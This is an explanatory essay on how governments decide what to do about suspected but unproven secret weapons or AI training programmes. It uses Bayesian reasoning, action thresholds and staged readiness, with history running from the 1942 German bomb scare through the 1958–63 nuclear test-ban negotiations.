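# Planning for Suspected but Unproven Secret Weapons and AI Programmes

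## How to decide when a secret programme is suspected but unproven

Governments sometimes have reason to suspect that another country is secretly building a weapon but cannot prove it, and they must decide how much to prepare anyway. American and British officials faced this problem in 1942, when they feared a German atomic bomb. Their successors faced it over hidden nuclear tests, biological weapons laboratories, Iraq's arsenal and Iran's nuclear work. In the past few years, researchers have also begun to plan for the possibility of a secret project to train an advanced AI system.

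Proof of a secret programme tends to come late, so a government that waits for it may face a finished weapon, but acting without it can mean sanctioning or bombing a country that has no such programme. Probability theory and decision theory help a government judge how far a piece of evidence should change its estimate and how sure it needs to be before a given step is justified, though they cannot settle whether the programme exists.

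### Detection, verification and response

A suspected programme is a weapons or AI effort for which there is some evidence beyond rumour, but no confirmation that other states or inspectors would accept. The programme does not have to breach a treaty. Germany was suspected of pursuing an atomic bomb in 1942, although it had not agreed to forgo one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses "covert projects" more narrowly, for prohibited work that continues in secret under an international agreement.

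Dealing with a suspected programme takes three capacities: detection, verification and response. Detection means noticing signs of a programme, as when an analyst sees a new tunnel in a satellite picture or a customs officer queries an odd purchase. Verification means settling, in a way that others accept, whether the programme exists. Response covers everything a government then does, from watching more closely to bombing the site. A country can be strong in one of these capacities and have almost none of another.

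*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. A verification system therefore has no legal hold on a state that never joined the treaty. A rival can still monitor such a state without its permission through national technical means, which are the rival's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. The rival may become privately certain, but it still lacks a procedure whose result a sceptical third country would have to take seriously.

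Detection also has to come early. UNIDIR proposes judging a system by whether it has a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation while there is still time to act. Even good detection can therefore fail if the response is too slow. If a weapon is twelve months away when the first sign appears and countermeasures take nine months to prepare, only three months remain to find out whether the sign was real. Deterrence also depends on the response. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a violator unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains.

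Verification cannot provide certainty about secret weapons or AI programmes. UNIDIR's handbook treats complete verifiability as unachievable, but also as unnecessary because even a modest chance of discovery deters some violators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material under agreements with states, a system called safeguards. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA promises "credible assurances" but concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. The same seems to be true of AI. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), nobody can fully rule out hidden computing facilities, even ones as large as 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip).

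### False alarms and misses

A government that has to judge without certainty can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a suspicion that it acts on, or asserts in public, when no programme exists. A miss is a real programme that nobody suspected, or that officials suspected but dismissed.

In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) illustrated the two kinds of error with an air-defence warning system, whose operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, stricter criteria against one generally make the other more likely.

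Nuclear accounting shows how reducing false alarms can make real thefts harder to detect. IAEA inspectors compare the material on a plant's books with what they can measure. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is seldom exactly zero because every measurement contains some error. The inspectors therefore need a cut-off beyond which a difference counts as suspicious, and the IAEA's glossary gives two typical ones, at two and three standard deviations from zero. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the two-deviation cut-off raises a false alarm in about 4.5% of audits and the three-deviation cut-off in about 0.3%. If someone has removed an amount equal to three standard deviations, the two-deviation cut-off detects the loss 84% of the time and the three-deviation cut-off 50% of the time.

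The IAEA generally sets its false alarm probability at a small value such as 1%, because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy. It reduces the chance of missing a theft mainly through more inspection effort. For example, suppose a thief must empty five of the 100 identical containers in a store to get the amount that inspectors worry about. By the agency's sampling formula, inspectors have to check 5 containers for a 20% chance of picking at least one emptied container, 13 for a 50% chance, and 37 for a 90% chance.

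Inspectors can do that only if they have a list of the containers. A secret plant isn't on any list, so a government looking for one has to rely on indirect signs and can only guess how often they are wrong.

### What one warning sign is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a sign should shift an estimate. Jack Zlotnick worked as an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) when it sponsored tests of the rule on strategic warning. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, used the form that deals in odds:

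revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst thinks troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, so the analyst assigns a deployment a ratio of 2. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however dramatic it looks.

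Suppose an intelligence service watches industrial sites of a certain type and believes, from experience, that 2% of them hide a weapons programme. A warning sign, such as a purchase that does not fit the site's declared business, appears at 60% of sites with a programme and 5% of innocent sites. All figures in this example are illustrative. Among 1,000 such sites, 20 hide a programme, and 12 of those show the sign. Of the 980 innocent sites, 49 also show it. So 61 sites show the sign and 12 of them hide a programme, which makes the probability of a programme at a site with the sign 12/61, or about 20%. The same calculation can be done in odds. The sign is 12 times as likely at a site with a programme as at an innocent one, so the initial odds of 1 to 49 become 12 to 49.

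If the probability that a site hides a secret programme is 2% to begin with, finding a sign that is twelve times as common in real programmes as at innocent sites still leaves the odds at about four to one against. Innocent sites are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Not finding the sign lowers the probability only to about 0.9%, because four in ten real programmes never show it.

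If a government screens 20 innocent sites a year with the same 5% error rate, an average of one a year will show the sign. If officials act on every sign, they will raise about ten false alarms in a decade, and other countries will stop listening well before then. Zlotnick therefore wanted a warning method that would catch sudden changes without "chronic resort to cry-wolf false alarms".

Officials could require a rarer sign, one that appears in 30% of real programmes and at 1% of innocent sites. Seeing it once would raise the probability of a real programme to 38%, and 20 innocent sites would produce a false alarm only about once every five years. But officials would miss 70% of real programmes, up from 40%.

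### The action threshold

Whether 20% is high or low depends on what the government proposes to do. Let $p$ be the probability that the programme is real, $C$ the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $L$ the net loss that acting averts if the programme is real. Acting brings an expected benefit of $pL$ and an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, so it is worthwhile when

$$pL > (1-p)C.$$

Rearranging for $p$ gives the action threshold, the probability above which a response is worth its cost:

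$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. In their case, $C$ is the harm of treating a healthy patient and $L$ is the benefit of treating a sick one. Only the ratio of $C$ to $L$ matters, so a planner can measure them in any unit.

More monitoring means extra satellite passes, a few more analysts, and perhaps a diplomatic question. If the site is harmless, the government has wasted a little money, so we set $C$ at 1. If the programme is real, early warning may save a great deal, so we set $L$ at 19. The threshold for more monitoring is then 1/20, or 5%.

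A military strike on an innocent site kills people, may start a war and damages the attacker's credibility for years. We set $C$ at 4 and $L$ at 1. $L$ is low because it is a net figure. Even a strike on a real programme brings casualties and retaliation, and it may delay the work without ending it, which reduces the benefit. The threshold is therefore 4/5, or 80%.

If the probability that the programme exists is 20%, monitoring has an expected benefit of about 3.7 and an expected cost of 0.8, while the strike has an expected benefit of 0.2 and an expected cost of 3.2. The same evidence therefore justifies the monitoring and rules out the strike. Arguing over whether the programme "really" exists would not improve either decision.

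The monitoring figure of 19 represents the loss that later steps can avert because the warning came sooner, since satellites avert no loss by themselves. If the government has no later steps ready, $L$ is smaller and the case for monitoring is weaker.

### Staged readiness

The gap between 5% and 80% is the reason for staged readiness, which means preparing responses in steps. Governments take minor, reversible steps on weak evidence and hold back major ones until the evidence is strong. The table also includes an intermediate step, a public accusation with a demand for inspection. It adds a second warning sign, equally strong and independent of the first, which multiplies the odds by 12 again and raises the probability to about 75%.

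| Response | C | L | Action threshold | After one sign (20%) | After two independent signs (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | 1 | 19 | 5% | Justified | Justified |
| Public accusation and demand for inspection | 2 | 3 | 40% | Not justified | Justified |
| Military strike | 4 | 1 | 80% | Not justified | Not justified |

Evidence in intelligence work usually arrives piecemeal. Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction* that it seldom proves one hypothesis and mostly shifts the probabilities as it accumulates. A plan with a single trigger for action is poorly suited to such evidence. If the threshold is low, the government bombs on a rumour, and if it is high, the government does nothing for years and then has to improvise.

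In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for a physician who can order a test before treating. The physician does not treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and tests first if it is in between. A government that puts the probability of a secret programme at 20% is in that middle range, where its best move is usually to find out more. How much it can do in response to a warning depends on how far it trusts the warning. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté‐Cornell and Neu, 1985) made this point about American nuclear forces, where the choice among four policies for answering a missile attack depended partly on how reliable the information from satellites, radars and computers was.

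Preparing a step is justified at a much lower probability that the programme exists than taking it. Drafting sanctions, training inspectors or agreeing with allies on what would count as proof wastes little if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Doing this work early also shortens the nine months of preparation in the earlier example.

The serious objection is that strong evidence may never come. If a real programme shows each sign 60% of the time, only 36% of real programmes show two independent signs, and about 22% show three, the number the example requires to pass 80%. A government that followed the table would therefore not strike nearly four in five real programmes. That may still be right, given the harm of striking innocent countries, but it is a serious drawback. Formal models of preventive war examine the pressure to act before the chance has gone. Staged readiness reduces the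 drawback only if the middle steps achieve something, for instance by getting inspectors onto the site or by making the programme slower and more expensive.

### Where the arithmetic is weak

The jump from 20% to 75% depended on two independent signs, but intelligence reports often are not independent. Two agencies may be relaying the same defector, or one may be repeating the other. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 20%. Even a single report is weaker evidence if its source is unreliable. Suppose the government learns of the sign from an informant who always reports it when it is present, but also reports it one time in ten when it is absent. His report raises the probability to only about 8%, well under half of what the sign itself would warrant.

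Analysts judge reports partly by what they already believe, which makes the reasoning circular. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who said in 1962 that they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish had a reason to discount these reports, so they could not correct that belief.

He found a related weakness in catch-all hypotheses such as "no attack". After many threats and military alerts, the only plausible form of "no attack" is heavy pressure short of invasion, and troop movements are almost as likely under that as under a real invasion plan. "No weapons programme" has the same weakness, because it covers both ordinary factories and secret military sites that do permitted work. Once guards and tunnels have made an ordinary factory implausible, a further sign of secrecy barely helps to distinguish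 a permitted military site from a weapons programme. If a permitted site would show that sign 50% of the time and a real programme would show it 60% of the time, seeing it raises the probability of a weapons programme only from 20% to 23%.

Officials openly dispute priors because history offers few comparable cases for estimating them. An official who starts at 0.5% ends at about 6% after the warning sign, one who starts at 10% ends at 57%, and one who starts at 25% ends at exactly 80%, the threshold for a strike. All three have read the same evidence correctly. Their estimates all exceed the 5% threshold for extra monitoring, which is another argument for cheap early steps, because people can agree on them without agreeing about the suspect. Only the third estimate reaches the strike threshold, so a dispute about bombing may really be a dispute about the prior.

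*Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of CIA projects that applied the method, reports many limitations and reservations, and describes its Middle East study as the most complex and in many ways the least satisfying. These problems are not a reason to prefer intuition to arithmetic because, as Zlotnick pointed out, analysts who use traditional methods also struggle with stale evidence, catch-all hypotheses and disbelief of reports that contradict prevailing opinion.

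A suspect that knows it is being watched changes its behaviour, which changes the error rates. If managers learn to avoid the sign, so that it appears in only 20% of real programmes instead of 60%, seeing it raises the probability from 2% to less than 8%, and not seeing it lowers the probability only to 1.7%. A government that still assumes 60% will be more reassured by the sign's absence than it should be. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game, in which an inspector who cannot be everywhere faces a violator who chooses when to cheat. The suspect's reaction can also help the government. President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba were meant to make the missiles less likely, and Zlotnick noted that an analyst who applied Bayes' rule mechanically would have counted the warnings as evidence that missiles were on the way.

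Preparation can itself look like a threat. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how the probability of war might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side reacts to what the other fears. A state that sees its neighbour rehearsing strikes may speed up its weapons programme, or start one it had only considered. The risk of frightening an innocent suspect belongs in $C$, the cost of a false alarm. If visible preparations raise the cost of extra monitoring from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 5% to 21%, and monitoring that was clearly justified at a probability of 20% is no longer worthwhile.

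Monitoring every party to an agreement on equal terms avoids most of this because it involves no accusation, but it is expensive. According to UNIDIR, the IAEA devotes enormous resources to checking all the non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though only a tiny minority might ever cheat.

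## 1942 to 1961: German and Soviet programmes that could not be seen

In the summer of 1942, American physicists had to guess how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. They had no inspectors in Germany and almost no intelligence, but their own work had convinced them that a bomb was feasible, and they respected their German colleagues. Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, reasoned in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due.

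Compton had no access to intelligence on German work, so his estimate was a prior with no evidence behind it. In his memo, he asked for more intelligence and argued for speeding up his own project. The United States moved from research to production that year through the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion. Germany made the opposite choice at about the same time. Its officials judged a bomb too big an undertaking for the war and thought it very unlikely that anyone else would build one.

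### Looking for the German bomb

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress towards a bomb. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg fairly easily, and saw no sign of industrial work on the scale needed for a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he too thought a German bomb unlikely, but that he would not treat the matter as settled until someone had explained away the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

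Groves had a point, since finding nothing is weak evidence unless the search would probably have found a real programme. But as the American plants grew, he could see how large a bomb programme had to be and how hard it would be to hide. Each month that the British saw nothing similar in Germany should therefore have been stronger evidence that Germany had no large bomb programme.

It made little difference to what he did. Even a very small chance of a German bomb justified continuing the Manhattan Project, because such a bomb would have been far more disastrous than a false alarm. No reassurance available in early 1944 could have made the chance small enough to justify stopping.

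Groves still wanted to know what German scientists had achieved. He had taken control of all atomic intelligence in 1943, and he backed a small unit, the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany to find out. Before the mission, according to The New York Review of Books, the Americans had only hints, such as a German stockpile of heavy water, which is useful for a nuclear chain reaction. The stockpile was good evidence of work on a reactor but much weaker evidence of a bomb.

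*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how the mission worked. Boris Pash, an intelligence officer, got the team to its targets, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit decided what was worth looking for. Goudsmit knew many European physicists personally but nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans captured him. Some of the team's findings were alarming. In Brussels in September 1944, a mining company's head of uranium told Pash that the firm had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since the occupation began.

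The evidence against a German bomb came from Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several nuclear physicists at the university. Alsos entered the city on 25 November 1944 and found papers that included, according to HistoryNet, correspondence with Heisenberg. Most of it was ordinary gossip between colleagues, neither coded nor classified, and only a reader who knew the people and the physics could interpret it. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Even he was unsure until the team had checked further, and Groves seems not to have accepted the conclusion until the Allies had seized the German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945.

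Goudsmit was right about how far the Germans had got, but historians dispute his explanation. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that the German effort was a weapons programme and that its scientists, contrary to Goudsmit's view, knew what they were doing. If he is right, the Americans correctly suspected a programme but misjudged its size and speed.

The finding did not stop the American project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist there to leave once it was clear that there was no race with Germany. By then the project's leaders had turned to Japan, which they did not suspect of building a bomb. Nobody had decided in 1942 what evidence would be enough to end or redirect the work.

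### Operation Peppermint

Compton also feared a weapon that Germany could have had much sooner. A working reactor produces intensely radioactive waste, which an enemy could scatter over a city or an army. In July 1942, Compton warned that such an attack might come "within the next few months" (quoted in Wellerstein 2013, *Fears of a German dirty bomb*). He assumed that the Germans already had a reactor running, but they did not get one to work before the war ended.

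A committee of Compton, the chemist Harold Urey and James Conant, a senior administrator of the bomb project, rated the danger as low but high enough to justify some precautions. The Chicago laboratory built 48 portable radiation meters in 1943. The Manhattan Project stored sets of instruments at its offices in Boston, Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Washington and trained a few officers to use them, while scientists in Chicago stood ready to assess any alarm. Groves rejected a public warning of a German atomic attack as too drastic for so remote a risk.

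The committee also recommended that the United States study radioactive weapons of its own if the military wanted to be able to retaliate in kind. The project largely dropped the idea. Wellerstein points out that such weapons could have been used to retaliate but not to deter Germany, because Germany would not have known about them.

By late 1943 Britain looked a likelier target than the United States, though still not a likely one. Groves's staff gave four officers from the American headquarters in Europe a secret briefing, a manual and some instruments. In the spring of 1944 he had the matter put to General Dwight Eisenhower, who was about to command the landings in Normandy and whose troops would be crowded into ports and onto beaches. American planners in Britain then drew up Operation Peppermint, which had three parts:

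- **Instruments.** Eleven survey meters, a Geiger counter and 1,500 packets of film that would darken if exposed to radiation went to England. Another 25 meters, five Geiger counters and 1,500 film packets stayed in the United States, ready to go by air with the highest priority.
- **Reports.** Medical staff had orders to report any unexplained fogging of photographic or X-ray film. Doctors also received a letter about a "mild disease of unknown etiology", which asked them to report further cases. The symptoms it listed, such as fatigue, nausea and reddened skin, were those of radiation sickness.
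- **A single channel.** All reports and equipment came under one headquarters, whose operations staff could act at once.

The letter let hundreds of doctors watch for radiation without knowing it. It also shows how much the planners would give up for secrecy. Eisenhower wrote to General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, on 11 May 1944 that he had told only a handful of people, to avoid a scare, and that no British or American commander taking part in the landings knew of the threat. He admitted that these arrangements were not enough to counter a real attack. He justified them partly by assuming that the Combined Chiefs of Staff had not raised the subject because they thought an attack would not happen. That inference was weak, since the Chiefs had their own reasons for keeping quiet. Wellerstein explains that officials could not discuss radioactive weapons openly without revealing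 the atomic project, whose existence was secret.

In the weeks before the landings, teams rehearsed with the equipment and surveyed bomb craters and troop assembly areas in Britain. They found no radioactivity, and the Allies never had to put the plan into effect. The false alarm cost little, and survey teams later used the instruments to measure fallout from the first American nuclear test and radiation at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

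Peppermint did the early steps of staged readiness well, and it would probably have detected an attack quickly. But it held back from telling the commanders, who would have needed to know before the attack. A general whose beach had just become radioactive would have had to learn what that meant and how to respond while his men were landing.

The precautions also addressed only one feared weapon. A reader's comment on Wellerstein's essay points to Harris and Paxman's 1982 history *A Higher Form of Killing*, which recounts how British scientists discovered Germany's nerve gas only in April 1945, when they took apart a captured shell. Germany had been producing it on an industrial scale. The Allies had missed this programme while preparing for a nonexistent radiological one, perhaps because the radiological programme they feared resembled their own research.

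### Air sampling and the first Soviet bomb

In September 1947 Eisenhower, by then the Army's chief of staff, gave the Army Air Forces the job of detecting foreign nuclear activity from its physical traces. According to the National Security Archive, this order led to the Atomic Energy Detection System. An Air Force office known as AFOAT-1 ran the system, which Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, dates to August 1948. The system is an early example of pre-positioned monitoring, which means putting sensors or access rights in place before any particular suspicion arises. According to Houghton, the consensus in Washington was that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb.

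An atomic explosion in the open air throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, where winds carry it across borders. Weather planes on routine flights could therefore collect evidence of a Soviet test without entering Soviet airspace. Each plane drew air through a filter paper, and technicians later measured the paper's radioactivity.

In early September 1949, a filter flown at 18,000 feet between Japan and Alaska registered 85 counts a minute. According to Northrup and Rock's account of the detection, this was 35 above the official cut-off, which the Air Force had recently halved from 100 to 50. Under the old cut-off, this filter would not have raised an alert, although a later one might have. The alert was the system's 112th, and none of the previous 111 had been caused by a Soviet bomb.

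The Air Force could tolerate 111 false alerts because each led only to more analysis. Had each led to an accusation against Moscow, the system would have done more harm than good. The contractor Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory examined the debris, and American officials consulted the British in secret. A low cut-off on the filters made it less likely that the Air Force would miss a nuclear test, and the laboratory work then ruled out the false alarms. Using two stages avoids the trade-off between missed tests and false alarms, provided that the second stage is much better than the first at telling them apart and that there is time to run it.

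On 9 September the director of the CIA told President Truman of an "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a report later published by Foreign Policy. He was not yet certain of the cause. By 23 September the analysts were sure, and Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. The bomb had gone off on 29 August, less than four weeks before the announcement.

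The monitoring gave Washington proof of a test that Moscow had not announced. Without it, American planners might have continued to assume for months or years that they had a monopoly. It also let Truman choose when to announce the test. According to History News Network, his announcement shocked Soviet leaders, who had not known that the United States could detect a test. The detection network later helped monitor the test moratorium of 1958–61.

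But the detection system gave no warning, because its detection threshold, the smallest event it could reliably detect, was a nuclear explosion. By the time a state tests a bomb, it has already finished most of the work that a rival might hope to obstruct. To detect the programme earlier, the Americans would have needed to know about Soviet mines, reactors and laboratories. Houghton blames their failure to learn this on the Americans as well as on Soviet secrecy. They had dismantled much of their wartime atomic intelligence organisation and rebuilt it without urgency because they believed they had ample time. With few facts from inside the Soviet Union, analysts often extrapolated from the American and German projects. The belief that the bomb was far off weakened the collection of evidence that might have corrected it.

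Because the Americans knew so little about either programme, they overestimated Germany's in 1942 and underestimated the Soviet Union's in 1949. A planner who knows almost nothing about a programme can't assume that an estimate of it will err on the side of caution.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. The CIA (1975) traces the start of the "missile gap" controversy to the intelligence estimate that followed, in which analysts judged that the Soviet Union was giving the missile extremely high priority and might have a crash programme for it. The missile and its tests were real, but nobody in Washington could see how many the Soviet Union was building, so analysts relied on what they thought it could build if it tried.

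An estimate of February 1960 projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and between 140 and 200 by mid-1961. Two months later, a group of analysts reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational launch site. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* records that the agencies re-examined the evidence on production and deployment, but they could not agree on what it meant. Their figures for mid-1961 ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department, and the official estimate was 50 to 100. The differences reflected assumptions about Soviet intentions as much as what analysts had observed.

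The dispute was hard to settle because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. A failure to find launchers could mean there were none or that nobody had flown over them. The Corona satellites, which returned their first film in August 1960, covered far more ground, and the launchers for the Soviet missile were large and should have been easy to spot. According to Military Wiki, a weaker source than the government papers, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, who had firmly believed in the missile gap, examined the photographs in early 1961 and found none of these launchers. In February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort.

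The official figure did not fall until September 1961, when the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25 launchers in an estimate reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The earlier projection of 140 to 200 had been at least five times too high, and perhaps as much as twenty. The new information that led to the cut also strongly supported the existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States.

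The United States did much more than increase its monitoring. After the Soviet launches of 1957, it arranged to base Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. In March 1961, a month after McNamara's remark, President Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the building of Polaris missile submarines and to double the production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. The false alarm was only part of the reason for these decisions. The Polaris programme and Atlas, the first American ICBM, were under way before the first Soviet satellite flew, and a force that could survive a surprise attack was attractive however many missiles the Soviet Union had.

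Still, these steps were costly and harder to reverse than an order for radiation meters. The Jupiters in Turkey became operational only after the agencies had revised their estimate. In October 1962, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement that got Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

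## 1958 to 1980: Nuclear test bans and ambiguous signals

Air filters detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 only because its debris had reached the open air. In September 1957 the United States exploded a bomb deep inside a Nevada hillside, in a test called Rainier. It released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons), and the rock held in all the radioactive material. Any government that wanted to ban nuclear tests now had to plan for a rival that tested underground, where the only sign detectable from abroad might be a small tremor.

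### What the Geneva experts proposed

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to police a test ban. They recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for intelligence officers, each post would have about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be inside the Soviet Union. The staff would collect fallout and record pressure waves, radio pulses and tremors. The experts expected good results for explosions of one kiloton or more in the air or the sea.

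Underground tests were much harder to identify, and they largely determined the size of the network. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at distant stations should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. One clear downward movement therefore rules out a bomb. But upward movements at every readable station do not prove that the event was a bomb, because it may have been an earthquake whose downward side no station recorded. With small events, background noise often hides the first movement.

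Small earthquakes are also common. About ten a day produce waves as large as those from the Rainier test, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical disputes. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take some 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Both sides adopted a compromise suggested by Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, which was meant to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these events a year to remain unidentified, and so suspicious, while American experts expected about 100.

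Inspectors would have to visit the sites of these events. Scoville describes them searching for recently used tunnels and signs of supplies, and perhaps drilling many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The Soviet delegation accepted inspection in principle, but the conference did not settle who could order an inspection. The Western governments wanted one for every unidentified event. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy, so it wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

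### The quarrel over yearly inspections

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958, and the three nuclear powers soon stopped testing while the talks went on. In January 1959 the American delegation reported discouraging results from Hardtack II, a series of tests in Nevada the previous October. They implied that many more earthquakes were as strong as a bomb of a given size. The Geneva network would therefore reach its 90% standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

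American officials had reason to trust the new figures. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American scientists at Geneva, told them the data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. But only two of the eight underground explosions in the series had produced signals good enough to use. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could not be distinguished from explosions was about zero.

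Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then argued that a violator could weaken the tremor by a factor of up to 300 by exploding a bomb in a large cavity. An American review panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it. The Americans had to consider evasion, but they gave less weight to its difficulty. By 1965 their project to test the idea had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to build the cavity.

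In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. It also proposed to inspect roughly 30% of unidentified events, which meant about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. Moscow at first refused to name a number and later offered three. The gap narrowed after the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy asked for eight to ten visits and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. In the talks, the Americans also wanted at least seven sealed automatic recording stations on Soviet soil, but the Soviets would accept only three. The talks ended on 31 January 1963 without agreement.

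The share of suspicious events that inspectors could visit depended on how many events there were. If twenty visits would cover 30% of them, there were about 67 a year, and three visits would have covered fewer than one in twenty. By August 1962, however, better earthquake records had cut the American estimate to between 10 and 15 events above magnitude 4.75. Three visits would have covered 20% to 30% of those, close to the share that the United States had considered a sufficient deterrent in 1960. This comparison makes the Soviet offer look better than it was, because the United States now wanted to ban smaller tests too, and smaller tremors were much more common.

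A quota would not have guaranteed access either. William Foster, the American arms control director, told Soviet negotiators that a quota would be futile if other rules could block a visit, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. In 1960, Moscow had proposed to allow an inspection only if seismologists could place the event within an area of 200 square kilometres, and to exclude anything deeper than 60 kilometres. An American nuclear test called Gnome showed in December 1961 how such rules could fail. The bomb went off outside the area that the seismic data indicated. Seismologists also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, but it was about 350 metres, so the Soviet rules would have treated the explosion as an earthquake and prevented an inspection.

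On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered a treaty covering only the atmosphere, space and the sea, and the negotiators completed one by 25 July. They left out underground tests because American officials did not trust seismometers alone to detect them and Moscow would not accept as many inspections as the Americans wanted. Even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections, Kennedy would probably have lacked the votes in the Senate. The treaty had no inspectors or control posts, so each party had to rely on its own national technical means.

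Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had asked for in 1963. A 1959 panel had recommended much more money for seismology, and the United States had paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standardized stations, most of them abroad. The network did not need Soviet permission. The seismic network planned under the 1996 test-ban treaty would monitor tests even better.

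The 1960 threshold was also stricter than the Americans realised. A magnitude of 4.75 corresponded to only about 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, because seismic waves travel differently through the rock there. American experts had no measurements from the site and had applied figures from Nevada. It is uncertain whether better figures would have produced a full ban, since Moscow still objected to inspectors and many senators distrusted Moscow.

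### Ikle's question

Iklé had warned in 1960 that detection alone might not deter a violator. In January 1961 he made the argument to a wider audience in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" The Foreign Service Journal (2009) quotes its central claim, that a violation's political and military consequences "alone will determine whether or not the violator stands to gain in the end". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) calls Iklé's question the fundamental one about compliance with arms control.

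In his earlier memorandum, Ikle considered four possible consequences of a detected violation. These were a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction in the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have held without the treaty, and measures that go further. All of them can fail. Other countries may not care, or may doubt the evidence. The injured government may not want to admit that its treaty has broken down, and rearming takes money, time and political support. A violator who expects these difficulties may cheat even if he is certain to be caught.

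At the American figure of 30%, deterrence depends heavily on the response to a discovered violation. Suppose that a violator gains 1 from a secret test if nobody catches him and loses $k$ if exposed, and that a visit to the right site always exposes him. With a 30% chance of a visit, cheating stops being worthwhile only if $0.3k > 0.7$, so he must stand to lose more than 2.3 times what he would gain from an undetected test. If inspectors find proof on only half their visits to real test sites, he must stand to lose about 5.7 times that gain. The diplomats spent years on the number of visits, which affects the chance of exposure but not the loss that follows, although the Western delegations had objected in 1958 that the Soviet draft treaty made no provision for sanctions.

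### The resumption of 1961 and the readiness commitments

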